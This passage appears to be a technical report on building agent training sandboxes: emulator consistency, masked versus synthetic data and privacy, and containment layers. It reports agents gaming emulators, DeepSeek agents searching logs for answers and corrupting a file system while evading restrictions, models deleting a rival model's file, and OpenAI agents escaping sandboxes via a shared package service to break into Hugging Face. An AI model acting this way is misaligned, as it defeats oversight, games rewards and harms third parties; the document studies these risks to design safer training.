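The simplest fault in a language model emulator is failing to keep a deleted file deleted. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes `report.txt` and gets no output. When the agent tries to read the file many steps later, the emulator should return an error. If it returns the file's contents instead, the agent learns that deletion is harmless.

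*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models keep track of such changes. In 400 cases from 167 environments, it gave seven leading models the exact state of a simulated system, the agent's call and the tool's source code, and asked for the tool's reply and a list of everything that changed. When the call changed nothing, every model got the resulting state right at least 99% of the time. When the call changed something, the models were right in only 10 to 23% of cases. Their accuracy was 36 to 72% for calls that made one change and at most 4% for calls that made five.

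In one case, a user returned a piece of equipment, which should have updated four fields and added an entry to a log. None of the seven models got this right, and at least five left out the log entry. Destructive commands often have such secondary effects. Deleting Railway's volume also deleted the backups stored on it, and an emulator that removed the volume but kept the backups would have made the deletion recoverable. The models did better when one call repeated the same simple change many times, such as blocking out ten consecutive dates. Clearing a batch of similar files may therefore be easier to emulate than dropping a table that other tables depend on.

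When the models got the state wrong, they often still returned the correct reply. In cases with at least three changes to the state, four of the models returned exactly the right message in 50 to 64% of their failures. Neither the agent nor a developer skimming the transcript would notice the error until a later step depended on the missing change.

These scores understate how good emulators are in one respect, because a state counted as wrong if any detail differed, even a clock time that the model could not have inferred. The models also ran without their reasoning modes. However, they were given the full state and the source code, whereas an emulator like *OccuBench*'s has to reconstruct the state from the history at every step.

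Small error rates add up over a long rollout. If each step has an independent 2% chance of contradicting something that happened earlier, the chance of at least one contradiction in 50 steps is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{50}\approx 0.64$$

In a GRPO group of 16 such rollouts, about ten would contain a contradiction. Staying under Auriel W's 5% limit on environment failures over 50 steps would require an error rate of about 0.1% per step, and at that rate a 300-step session would still have a 26% chance of a contradiction. The 2% is only an illustration. Real errors also tend to cluster, which would leave more rollouts clean and the others worse, and many contradictions, such as a changed file date, are harmless. But errors are most likely when an action changes the state, as destructive actions do.

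GRPO compares rollouts on the same task and assumes that they differ only in what the agent did. If the emulator makes up the contents of `old_export` anew for each rollout, one agent may find orders there while another finds junk, and their scores will differ by luck. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) addresses this in training with fully emulated tools by including a list of the task's earlier calls and responses in the emulator's prompt, so that the same call gets the same response. For a server, the list would also have to record the state at the time of each call. Otherwise the emulator would reuse a directory listing from before a deletion, and the deleted folder would reappear.

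### Errors that favour the agent

An emulator can also let the agent succeed with actions that would fail in the real system. Long and colleagues had an agent attempt ALFWorld's household tasks in an ordinary emulator, then replayed the same actions in the real game. The agent succeeded in 97% of the emulated tasks, but only 3% of its action sequences worked on replay. It succeeded 93% of the time when it worked directly in the real game, so the tasks were not too hard for it. In a second game, about science experiments, success fell from 92.5% in emulation to 45% on replay.

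In the paper's example, the agent typed `put` where the game accepts only `move`. The real game would have done nothing, but the emulator reported that the object was in place, and everything afterwards was consistent with that mistake. A container running real software would not have accepted the command. Since most household tasks involve placing something, this error may explain much of the fall to 3%, and emulators of other software might do far better.

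Long and colleagues didn't train the agent, so it had not learned to exploit the emulator, but reinforcement learning would create an incentive to do so. For example, an agent might type `clean-disk --keep-important`, a command that doesn't exist. A real shell would return an error, but an emulator might report that it has freed 20 gigabytes and kept the orders. That rollout would earn full reward for very little work, and training would make the invented command more likely. The agent would look careful throughout training without learning anything about inspecting folders.

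The risk is greater when the emulator also assigns the reward, as in both DreamGym and the office experiment. The same model then generates the consequences and scores them, so one error can produce both a false result and a high score for it. An agent could also influence the result through the text of its commands, such as a comment claiming that it has already checked the backup. The successful transfer to real benchmarks suggests that such exploits did not dominate those training runs. But the benchmarks did not score rare, destructive actions, so the transfer results can't rule out exploits there.

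### Emulated, mocked and real services

A mock, a simple program that returns prepared responses, falls between an emulator and real software. Nubank, a digital bank, combines mocks with live services to test its customer-service agents, according to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026). Tools that only read information, such as a search of the help pages, can stay connected to the real service, while tools that change something return artificial responses in the right format. A batch of 100 simulated sessions takes less than ten minutes and has caught failed tool calls before they reached customers. But this setup does not test persistent state or side effects, which are what a destructive hazard consists of.

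| | Emulated service | Mocked service | Real software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Little to set up, but every step needs a call to a model | Some programming for each tool, then almost nothing | The most to set up and reset |
| Consistency | Deteriorates over long rollouts | Exact, but a deletion has no effect unless the mock keeps state | The same as in production, if resets work |
| Range of hazards | Anything a developer can describe | Only what a developer has programmed | Anything the software can do, provided the developer can install it |
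| Typical fault | Deleted data reappears | The service reports a deletion that never happened | Damage left over from the previous rollout |

The main advantage of an emulator is the number of tools it can cover. *CM2* mentions a model with only 1.5 billion parameters that simulates more than 20,000 tools, far more than anyone could install. *EnvACE* (2026) describes fixed, executable environments as well grounded but costly to build and scale.

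For an ordinary server, this advantage hardly matters. A container can run `rm`, Git and PostgreSQL cheaply and exactly, and emulators don't imitate them especially well. When Long and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol predict the next response from a plain prompt, a judging model scored its predictions 56 out of 100 for terminal sessions and 89 for an employee-benefits portal. Emulation makes more sense for cloud providers, payment systems and other services that a developer can't run locally.

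### Keeping the state in code

In a hybrid, a program keeps the record of what exists, and a language model handles the parts where flexibility matters more than exactness. Two systems from 2026 show how this can work.

Long and colleagues' own system, Trace2Env, starts from recordings of the original software. It extracts the available commands, the kinds of state they affect, rules about their effects and examples of real output. During a rollout, the emulator uses this material to propose a response and a list of changes to the state. A program tries the changes on a copy, checks them against the rules, and saves them only if they pass. At later steps, the emulator starts from the saved state instead of inferring the state from the whole history.

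On the household tasks, the agent's success in emulation fell from 97% to 88%, but 85% of its action sequences now worked on replay, up from 3%. The emulator correctly treated `put` as having no effect, and the agent found the right command. On the science tasks, replay success rose only from 45% to 60%. The saved state accounted for only part of the improvement. In a separate test of single responses, the checking program without the recorded material raised the average score from 69.5 to 70.8, and the full system reached 75.9. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025) also found that showing the emulator relevant recordings made its output more consistent and realistic, even when the collection was small.

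The second system, described in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), generates whole websites for training. Code handles navigation, scrolling and typing, and calls a language model only for certain events, such as submitting an order. The model then proposes a change to the database. The program accepts the change if it touches only permitted fields and breaks none of the site's rules, and otherwise leaves the database unchanged. Calls to the model are rare even in long sessions, so it has few opportunities to introduce an error.

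Zhang and colleagues also found that, before any checks, their 500 generated sites had an average of 12.4 defects each, and only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. Automatic checks and repairs before training raised this share to 94.8%. In an environment with a destructive hazard, such defects could block the safe route.

Both systems still let a model propose changes, and their checks can confirm only that a change is allowed. The model could delete the wrong volume and still pass the checks. It could also delete a volume but leave its backups intact, unless someone has written a rule connecting the two. For destructive hazards, it seems better to have code determine every change and the model write only text.

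For a hazard based on PocketOS, the program could keep three lists: the volumes, the backups on each volume, and the operations each token permits. A call to `volumeDelete` with a valid token would always remove the volume and every backup on it. The language model would write the documentation, log entries and messages from colleagues, and could read the lists but not change them. A deleted volume could then never reappear, and an invented command would fail because the program has no such operation.

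This design also lets the grader compare the state in the three lists before and after a rollout with a few lines of code. A pure emulator has no state apart from the transcript, so a grader would have to rely on another model's reading of it.

The program is small, but the developer has to know how the real service behaves. An emulator simulating a cloud provider would probably store backups separately from the data, because most descriptions of good practice recommend it. That would remove the feature that made the PocketOS deletion so destructive. Emulators are more useful earlier, for finding failures, which was ToolEmu's purpose. A developer can run an agent through thousands of invented situations, pick out those where it destroys something, and rebuild the most credible ones in code before training on them.

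## Should the sandbox hold synthetic data or masked copies of real data?

A program can track exactly which volumes and tables exist, but a developer still has to fill them with data. The agent relies mostly on what it finds there to decide what is safe to delete. It can check names such as `old_export`, dates, sizes, links from other tables, and signs of use such as rows added today. If this evidence is missing or contradictory, the agent can't make better choices by being careful.

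Developers can fill the sandbox with a masked copy of a production database, in which identifying values have been replaced, or with synthetic data, which are generated records about people and firms that do not exist. The masked copy includes realistic details that no developer had to think of, but it still describes real people.

### Masking a database without breaking it

Masking usually combines several operations, each of which can destroy evidence that the agent needs. The developer cuts the database down to a subset that fits in a sandbox, replaces names and identifiers with invented ones, shuffles some columns so that their values move to different rows, and shifts dates by a random number of days.

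Subsetting breaks the links between tables if the developer samples each table separately. With 1% of the customers and a separate 1% of the orders, only about one sampled order in a hundred still has its customer. The developer has to sample customers first and then collect everything linked to them. Shuffling does more damage. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Era by Eon Benchmark* that shuffling every column independently preserves each column's distribution but destroys every relationship between columns. An invoice may then predate its order.

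Replacing real values can remove a hazard altogether. Suppose an online shop's database stores a customer number with each order and an order number with each invoice. The database deletes linked records together, so removing a customer also removes that customer's orders and invoices. A user asks the agent to remove everyone who has not logged in for a year. One of them, customer 4471, still owes money on an invoice, and deleting the customer would destroy the only record of the debt. The safe approach is to check for unpaid invoices first.

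| | Original | Each table masked independently | Masked consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's number in `customers` | 4471 | 9023 | 9023 |
| Customer's number in `orders` | 4471 | 1187 | 9023 |
| Order's number in `orders` | 88120 | 30514 | 30514 |
| Order's number in `invoices` | 88120 | 77260 | 30514 |
| Invoices lost if the agent deletes the customer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With independent masking, the order belongs to customer 1187, who does not exist. A database that enforces links would reject this row, so the developer has to turn off the rule that enforces them. The same rule makes deletions spread to linked rows, so deleting customer 9023 now removes one row and no invoices. An agent that deletes without checking gets full marks. Looking for unpaid invoices first turns up none and wastes a few commands, so training would teach the agent to stop looking.

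The remedy is to compute each replacement from the original value and a secret key, so that customer number 4471 becomes 9023 wherever it appears. If the formula used no secret key, anyone who knew the formula could run every possible customer number through it and recover the originals.

Consistent masking can still mislead the agent. If a script gives every customer an email address ending in `example.com`, all the accounts look like test accounts, and an agent that deletes them for that reason has made a reasonable inference from the data. Masking also tends to miss names in free text, such as a customer's employer mentioned in a support note.

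### Dates and amounts that identify a customer

Masking has given customer 9023 an invented name but kept the real purchases: €1,249.00 on 3 March, €86.40 on 17 March and €312.75 on 2 June. A colleague who remembers the customer's new laptop and roughly when the other parcels came can search for that pattern. Suppose there are 100,000 customers, each remembered purchase fits one in 500 of them, and the purchases are independent of each other. The first purchase then leaves about 200 candidates, the second leaves an average of 0.4 people besides the right one, and the third leaves practically nobody else.

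Narayanan and Shmatikov showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (2008) that people can be identified in real data even after their names are removed. They studied the film ratings of 500,000 Netflix subscribers, which Netflix had published without names. They could find a subscriber's record from two to eight ratings, even with dates up to 14 days off and some details wrong. For the vast majority of subscribers, no other record in the data was similar. Using public reviews on the Internet Movie Database, they found the records of known users and uncovered their apparent political preferences.

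Their method treats noise in the data the same as mistakes in the attacker's memory, so shifting dates by a few days offers little protection. If the developer uses larger shifts but moves all of one customer's dates by the same amount, the gaps between purchases (14 and 77 days in the example) still identify the customer. If each customer's dates move by a different amount, an active customer may appear absent for a year, which falsifies the evidence in the deletion task. A single shift for the whole database keeps the evidence intact, but anyone who knows the date of one purchase can work out the shift and undo it.

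Ordinary personal details are just as revealing in combination. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) estimated in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. This figure comes from a statistical model. Few shops record 15 demographic attributes, but a purchase history easily makes up for the missing ones.

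### Generating records

Writing rules is the most transparent way to generate data. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds a fictional company from its industry, size, business model, list of software and a random seed. The program creates the employees first, then the customers, then the deals, support tickets and calls, so that later records refer to records that already exist. Each new seed produces a new company, and rerunning the program with the same seed reproduces it.

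The program uses a table of 13 statistical targets instead of learning from a real dataset. One target, for example, is that about 8% of support tickets are urgent. Three of the targets are estimates with no source. The program also plants flaws in 3% of records and keeps former employees' records assigned to owners who no longer exist. An agent asked to clear out former employees' accounts would face a realistic hazard there.

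Statistical models learn the patterns in a real database and produce new rows that follow them. Some represent which columns depend on which others. Diffusion models, a newer type, learn to turn random noise into plausible records. These methods can imitate a particular firm more closely than general rules can, but they need that firm's data.

Language models can write records for a specific task. In *Agent World Model* (2026), which generates reinforcement learning environments, a language model works out what each task requires and writes database records that make the task possible from the start. *AutoBuddy* (2026) simulates an organisation with generated events and uses code to compute their correct outcomes from fixed rules.

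*SynthCorp* (2026) argues against the common shortcut of generating a clean database and then adding random errors, because no business events lie behind those errors. In a real company, a second table called `customers_new` may exist because someone abandoned a migration halfway, and the migration will have left a script, a ticket and a few messages from irritated colleagues. A careful agent could find these and learn which table is in use, but it would have no such evidence if a generator had merely duplicated the table.

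### What synthetic data reveal about real people

Data generated purely from rules and public statistics can't expose real customers, but data from a model trained on real records can. *Synthetic Data* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020) tests models trained on real records with a guessing game. The attacker chooses one person's record, sees 1,000 synthetic records, and guesses whether that person's record was among the 1,000 real ones used to train the model. The privacy gain is 1 if the synthetic data don't help the attacker at all, and 0 if the attacker is always right.

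People with typical records had gains close to 1, but outliers, such as patients with unusually large hospital bills, often had lower gains. Under one attack on Texas hospital data, four of the five outliers had an average gain below 0.8 with all three kinds of model, and one outlier had a gain below 0.005 with one kind. Stadler and colleagues couldn't predict which records a given model would expose. Masking did not do better overall. A masking procedure based on one from NHS England protected two of the five outliers well, but left the other three with a gain of 0.3 or less under at least one attack.

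More recent attacks exploit the links between tables. In *FERMI*, Mahyar, Shafieinejad and colleagues (2026) tried to detect which bank records a diffusion model had learned from. They allowed a false-positive rate of 10%, at which random guessing would detect 10% of the records. With access to the model's weights, they detected 39% when the model had learned from a single table and 77% when that table had first been joined to a related one. On census data, using only the synthetic records, they detected 35% and 50%. For one of the three model types, they detected only about 13% of the bank records, with or without the join. Still, the links a deletion hazard relies on can also make the people in the data easier to detect.

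Developers may not notice such leaks. According to *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (2026), the usual check, which measures each synthetic record's distance from the closest real one, misses weaknesses that guessing attacks reveal. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) examined methods that build each synthetic record from a small group of similar real ones. Its attack linked synthetic records to real ones orders of magnitude more often than chance, which was between 1 in 450 and 1 in 20,000.

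Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on these leaks. A randomised method *M*, such as one that trains a model and outputs synthetic records, is ε-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]$$

for every set of possible outputs *O* and every two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's data. Whatever the method produces, it would have been almost as likely to produce it without that person. At ε = 0.1, the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most about 1.11.

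In Stadler and colleagues' game, this should guarantee a privacy gain of at least 0.89, but with existing software two of the five hospital outliers had gains below 0.1. The programs had read each column's range directly from the real data, without protection, so one very large bill could reveal that its patient was included. Repairing the programs mostly solved the problem. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards agency NIST, is meant to help organisations judge promises such as a software vendor's claim that nobody can re-identify anyone in its data.

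Differential privacy, even when implemented correctly, hides the influence of any single record. This is a drawback in a sandbox because hazards often depend on one unusual record, such as the only unpaid invoice of a dormant customer. A developer who uses differential privacy would have to add those records by hand afterwards.

### When the data enter training

A company that uses masked data for ordinary software tests can delete the copy afterwards. But a model trained on that data may memorise some of it, and resetting the sandbox removes nothing from the model's weights. If a customer later asks the company to erase their data, it can easily delete the database row but will find it harder to remove any traces from the trained model.

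A model probably memorises less during reinforcement learning than during ordinary training on text, because trainers usually update the weights based only on the words the agent wrote, not the ones it read. But agents copy what they read into what they write. A command that deletes a customer by email address contains the address, and if the rollout scores well, training makes the model more likely to produce that address again. The same record may appear in thousands of rollouts. The transcripts also contain customer data and go to graders, judging models and staff, so a company has to protect them as well as the database.

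The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU privacy regulators, addresses this risk in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which mention attacks that extract data from supposedly anonymous AI models. Under the guidelines, an AI model or synthetic dataset fails one of the tests for anonymity if someone can query or prompt it to obtain new, meaningful information about a particular person.

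### What regulators expect

Data pass these three tests, and can safely count as anonymous, if they contain no unique combination of values belonging to one person, if nobody can link them to other records about that person, and if they support no specific and meaningful inference about anyone. The shop's masked database fails the first test because few customers share a purchase history to the day and the cent. Data that fail a test may still be anonymous, but the company then has to analyse whether someone could identify a customer by means they are reasonably likely to use. The EDPB expects AI agents to make such attacks cheaper, and says that contracts forbidding re-identification are not enough by themselves.

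Replacing names and numbers is usually only pseudonymisation, which EDPB's *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* explains weakens the link to a person without cutting it. The guidelines give the example of a retailer that sends customer records to an agency for analysis. Because the retailer can identify the customers and the agency works on its behalf, the records are personal data for both. The same presumably applies to a start-up that builds training environments for a retailer. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that the consultation on the guidelines ran until 30 October 2026, so the details may change.

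American guidance focuses less on definitions and more on reducing the use of real data. Under a NIST control reproduced in SPARTA's *PM-25*, organisations should limit or minimise the personal information they use in internal testing, training and research, and authorise its use where it is necessary. ("Training" here probably means training staff, but the control would cover a sandbox as testing or research.) A related control requires organisations to protect a test environment as strictly as any live data in it. The IRS, the US tax agency, generally wants organisations to use dummy data instead of live tax records. These rules do not forbid masked snapshots, but they make them much less convenient, because a sandbox is meant to let an agent make mistakes.

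### How existing workplaces get their data

Most simulated workplaces combine real and invented material. For *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) filled the internal websites of an imaginary software firm with data from real software projects and records they wrote themselves. Public projects have a real history and raise fewer privacy problems, though a model may have memorized them during training. *APEX-Agents* (2026) contains 33 project worlds in banking, consulting and law. Experts invented scenarios based on their own work and acted them out, with one playing the customer. This produces plausible records, but making thousands of environments this way would be expensive.

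*WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) comes closest to a masked snapshot. A real company donated its records, and the researchers removed identifying details and rewrote the records as those of a fictional pharmaceutical firm. Some employees at the fictional firm can see 775 files. The researchers asked two experts to pick the files required for each of eight tasks, as is done for most benchmarks, and the experts typically chose nine per task.

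Agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria with the selected files, but only 68.0% with everything the employee could see, because the evidence was harder to find. They read what they needed for 90.4% of the criteria in the small collections and 72.8% in the full ones, and once they had read it, they did about equally well in both. Training environments could have the same weakness. If the warning is always in one of nine files, the agent doesn't need to learn how to search for it. However, this experiment did not involve deletions, and both conditions used the same rewritten records. It shows the value of including a lot of irrelevant material, which a generator could also supply.

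It is less clear whether models notice artificial records. Gruenbaum and colleagues wrote a detector that looks for typical signs, such as customers called Dunn, Dunn2 and Dunn3, timestamps at identical intervals, or the same number of contacts for every account. It flagged 55.2% of records from the first version of their generator and none after five rounds of improvement. But the detector checks only a fixed list of signs, and they used its results to guide the improvements. They acknowledge that a stronger detector might still recognise the templated text.

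There seems to be no published test of whether a language model can tell real tables from generated ones. Such a test would be easy to run by showing a model both kinds and asking which are real, much as OpenAI did with its simulated tools. The result would matter because an agent can also infer from artificial records that it is being tested.

An agent may also notice that the synthetic data is small. The generator takes about nine minutes to create a company with 20,000 employees, and the result takes up 25 megabytes, while GitLab's database held 300 gigabytes. An agent that checks the size of a 25-megabyte "production" database before deleting it would have good reason to think the database unimportant.

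### Which hazards need real structure

Masked snapshots contain complications that a developer would not think to invent, such as a table with a misleading name on which a yearly report depends. But a snapshot describes one company at one moment, so after thousands of rollouts an agent could remember that `refunds` matters in this database. A generator can create a new company for each task, with a correct answer that is known exactly. *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that monitor websites, adds that developers can pause, script and exactly replay a synthetic world, which they cannot do with a live platform.

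Many destructive hazards come from software or from acting on the wrong target, and synthetic data is enough to reproduce these. But other hazards depend on years of undocumented decisions.

| Hazard | Source of the danger | Suitable contents |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a customer also deletes unpaid invoices | A rule in the database | Generated, with consistent links |
| An address labelled "test" leads to the live database | A wrong label | Generated |
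| A deletion command has too broad a condition | Rows that almost match the request | Generated |
| A table looks abandoned, but a yearly job reads it | A use that nobody documented | Structure taken from a real system |
| Two tables are linked only in an application's code | A link that the database does not enforce | Structure taken from a real system |
| Duplicate records contain different corrections | Years of separate edits | Structure and history taken from a real system |

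Existing benchmarks have techniques that could be used to generate the hazards. In part of their benchmark, Gruenbaum and colleagues add rows that meet all but one of a question's conditions, then run programs that deliberately take shortcuts to make sure they give wrong answers. Their simulators block every change, but in a version that allowed deletion, the same rows would become the hazard. If the user wanted to remove failed jobs in one region, a command that omitted the region would also delete the failed jobs in other regions. The developer could run such commands before training to confirm that each one deletes data that should have been kept.

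*Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) adds misleading datasets to a synthetic database that mirrors a production one. One is labeled as covering six months but holds only two weeks of data. In a training environment, an agent that trusted this label might delete the real six-month archive as a duplicate.

For the other hazards, a company can supply the structure of its database without the rows: how its tables refer to each other, how large they are, when anyone last used them, which scripts read them, and how its staff name old copies. A generator can then fill this structure with fictional customers. Names of tables and scripts can reveal business secrets, and a statistic about a very small group can still expose someone, so a person has to review what leaves the company. But the sandbox still includes the yearly job that reads an apparently abandoned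 table, and the customers' purchases do not have to leave the company.

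## How is damage contained while the agent trains?

An agent's commands run on real machines inside a company's network, even when the customers it deletes are invented. A command is more likely to damage something outside the sandbox during training than during use. In training, the agent samples from a wide range of commands, so over many attempts it tries unlikely ones, and no user is watching. If reaching outside the sandbox raises the agent's score, training makes it do so more often.

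Suppose that one rollout in 100,000 damages something outside, and that a training run consists of a million rollouts. With *p* as the probability per rollout and *N* as the number of rollouts, the expected number of damaging events is

$$E = Np = 1{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{100{,}000} = 10$$

The chance that none of the million rollouts causes damage is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about 1 in 22,000. For a 99% chance of no damage, *p* has to be about 1 in 100 million. A rate that low is hard to establish by testing, since 95% confidence would take about 300 million test rollouts without an incident.

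Developers therefore rely on several barriers. If three barriers each fail in one rollout in 1,000, and fail independently, all three fail together in one rollout in a billion. But if a single fault can disable all three, and occurs once in 100,000 rollouts, the expected number of events in a million rollouts is back to ten.

OpenAI controls models more strictly in research than in public use. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's policy, this is partly because models in research have not finished their safety training. Researchers also run larger set-ups than customers do, in one case 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem, and nobody looks at each action individually. The UK's AI Security Institute agrees in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier,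 during development.

### What each layer stops

| Layer | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Ordinary commands that would change files outside the sandbox | Crashes of the operating-system kernel that containers share |
| Micro virtual machine | Most crashes and break-outs that exploit a shared kernel | Traffic over the network |
| Blocked outbound network | Changes to outside services | Misuse of the services that remain open |
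| Worthless credentials | Logins to real accounts with a token from the sandbox | Real tokens that the agent finds elsewhere |
| Copy-on-write snapshot | Permanent loss of the environment's own files | Effects outside the sandbox, such as a sent email |
| Quotas | One rollout using up the disk, memory or processor time of others | Small, precise damage |
| Separate accounts for building and running | Answers that the builder left behind | Answers available elsewhere |
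| Halt switch | Continued or repeated damage | Whatever happens in the first seconds |

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of such layers. It describes the platform that runs sandboxes for reinforcement learning at the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek. One unit of about 160 machines starts around three million sandboxes a day and can have 380,000 open at once. If one in 100,000 of the sandboxes started each day caused outside damage, there would be about 30 such events a day.

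A container has its own files and network connection but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the other containers on the machine. A micro virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes it safer. A DSec machine has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 micro virtual machines, so the safer option needs roughly four times as much hardware. One machine can run this many because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model to choose the next command. About 90% of sandboxes use no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request. DeepSeek also runs its containers inside larger virtual machines, so an agent that breaks out of a container is still inside a virtual machine.

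The shared kernel is a problem even when agents intend no harm. One DeepSeek agent searched every file on the system for a piece of text and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another was supposed to send attack commands to a separate target machine but ran them in its own container. A kernel crash stops the other containers that depend on that kernel, and the trainer then penalises agents that did nothing wrong unless it discards their rollouts. Environments that invite destructive commands therefore seem worth running in micro virtual machines despite the overhead, at least where the agent has administrator rights.

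DSec sets network rules for each task. A task might allow downloads from the Python package index but not from the JavaScript one, and a filter outside the agent's control rejects everything else. The computers that hold the model can reach the sandboxes only through a single gateway. Agents have still misused the allowed services. Some used a package service for the Go programming language to fetch code from GitHub, and others installed newer releases of software to look for a finished version of the code they were supposed to write.

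A hazard like the one at PocketOS requires a token for the agent to find, and that token should work only on the imitation service in the sandbox. If the agent needs a real login, the developer can issue a separate one for each rollout and cancel it afterwards. The developer can also plant a token that raises an alarm if anyone uses it outside the sandbox.

With copy-on-write snapshots, restoring a destroyed environment takes little time or storage. Many sandboxes share the same read-only files, and each has a private layer on top for its own changes. When an agent deletes `old_export`, the system hides the folder by adding a marker to the private layer and leaves the shared copy intact. To reset the environment, the system discards the private layer. Before the reset, the grader can read that layer to see everything the rollout added, changed or deleted. The developer should combine the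 layers outside the sandbox, because an agent with administrator rights might otherwise read the shared copy and be able to reverse the deletion.

This design also saves time. When Huang and colleagues attached the task files as a shared layer instead of unpacking them in every sandbox, a test workload finished in 45 minutes rather than 79. The design works less well for databases, because changing one row can copy an entire large file into the private layer. DSec avoids this in its micro virtual machines by using snapshots that work on small blocks of the disk.

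Interruptions can also cause errors. Training jobs stop when other work needs the GPUs, and rerunning a half-finished rollout's commands could apply a migration or deletion twice. To avoid this, DSec used to reuse the recorded results of completed commands. It now keeps the rollout running outside the GPU cluster, where interruptions don't affect it.

Quotas limit simpler accidents. An agent at DeepSeek ran `yes`, a command that prints the same line forever, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of output, so a quota has to cover the platform's logs as well as the sandbox's disk.

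Agents build many of DeepSeek's environments, and an agent that builds one may leave the reference answer behind. In the migration environment, the trained agent could learn to protect `refunds` from a leftover list of tables that must survive. DeepSeek therefore gives builders and trained agents separate accounts and removes leftover data before it saves an environment. Its agents nevertheless searched the platform's logs for answers. After engineers restricted access, one agent's attempt to get around the restriction corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down. Huang and colleagues concede that their access controls are not a general defence against destructive behaviour.

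### Harm that the reward does not ask for

The agents at DeepSeek were looking for answers that would raise their scores. In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied harmful actions that earn no reward. They trained eight open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on ordinary programming problems, ran each program the model wrote, and rewarded the model when the program passed tests. They also added a situation to the model's instructions, such as a developer called Bob complaining that another team's new model, stored in a named file, will make all his work worthless. In the paper's example, the trained model's program solves the programming problem, which is unrelated to Bob's complaint, and also deletes the file.

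The researchers wrote 108 sets of instructions, of which 36 told the model to do harm, 36 hinted at it, and 36 gave only the background. Other situations concerned a model's own survival or a conflict between its goals and someone else's. A training run counted as risky if it included at least one harmful action.

| What the instructions contained | Llama 3.1 8B | Range of the other seven models |
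|---|---|---|
| An explicit instruction to do harm | 100% | 21–92% |
| A hint | 85.6% | 6–49% |
| Background only | 74.4% | 3–29% |

Two Qwen3 models that reason before answering had the lowest rates, and they mostly concentrated on the programming problem. But when the researchers moved the background from the instructions to a file in the working folder, the rates for these two models rose from 3% and 6% to 84% and 69%. The agent was likely to notice the file, because it was called `important_msg.txt` and the task required looking through the folder. Still, a sandbox with realistic tickets and messages contains plenty of such text, and a developer who invents a quarrel between colleagues to make the sandbox more realistic may accidentally add a hazard.

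The rates exaggerate how often harm occurs, because one harmful rollout is enough for a whole run to count as risky. In one case, the researchers tracked the share of harmful rollouts over time. That share fell quickly, but not to zero, when the model earned reward only for passing the tests. It rose when the model also earned reward for following its instructions, which were to leak data. The models are small and the situations contrived. Zhang, Lu and colleagues expect such behaviour to be sporadic in current practice.

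The study therefore can't give a value of *p* for a large training run, but it does give a reason to keep the trainer's files, such as saved copies of the model, out of reach of the code that the model writes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found several open-source training projects with no sandbox, and a sandbox program that allows access to the network and local files by default.

### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

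In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its products use, so the incident is a poor guide to how released models behave. It is more useful for building training environments, because OpenAI's August technical report traces some of the behaviour back to training.

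No model had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Some of these were impossible, or close to it, and others may only have been very hard. The 198 made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on an improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. Agents that worked longer on a task also had more time to look around.

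OpenAI had accidentally created similar tasks in training. In May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open because its network access was blocked. It kept looking for another way to get them. In another task, a post on an imitation social network had to show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gained administrator rights, changed the time, and received the reward. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, such probing became more common as training went on.

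Even a few faulty tasks can have a large effect. If 15 rollouts in a group of 16 fail and one succeeds by leaving its sandbox, GRPO reinforces the successful rollout as strongly as it would discourage a single destructive rollout among 15 careful ones. A caution environment could easily include a faulty task like this. For example, if completing the migration task safely requires a backup program that is not installed, and the network blocks the download, the agent can succeed only by being reckless or by getting around the block.

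The other lesson is that a shared service can connect sandboxes that are otherwise isolated. OpenAI had cut its sandboxes off from each other and from the public internet, but many runs used the same service to install software packages, with the same login, and agents could write to it. An agent that needed a missing file left a note there, other agents found the note, and the notes grew into the message board. The service also became the main route to the internet.

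If two sandboxes can both write to something, such as a cache, a log or a shared index page, it connects them. Giving each run its own read-only copy of the packages would remove this connection. It would also protect the training signal, because GRPO compares rollouts as separate attempts, and a note from one can give another the answer.

The response was also slow. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the test and the package service, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

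### What OpenAI changed

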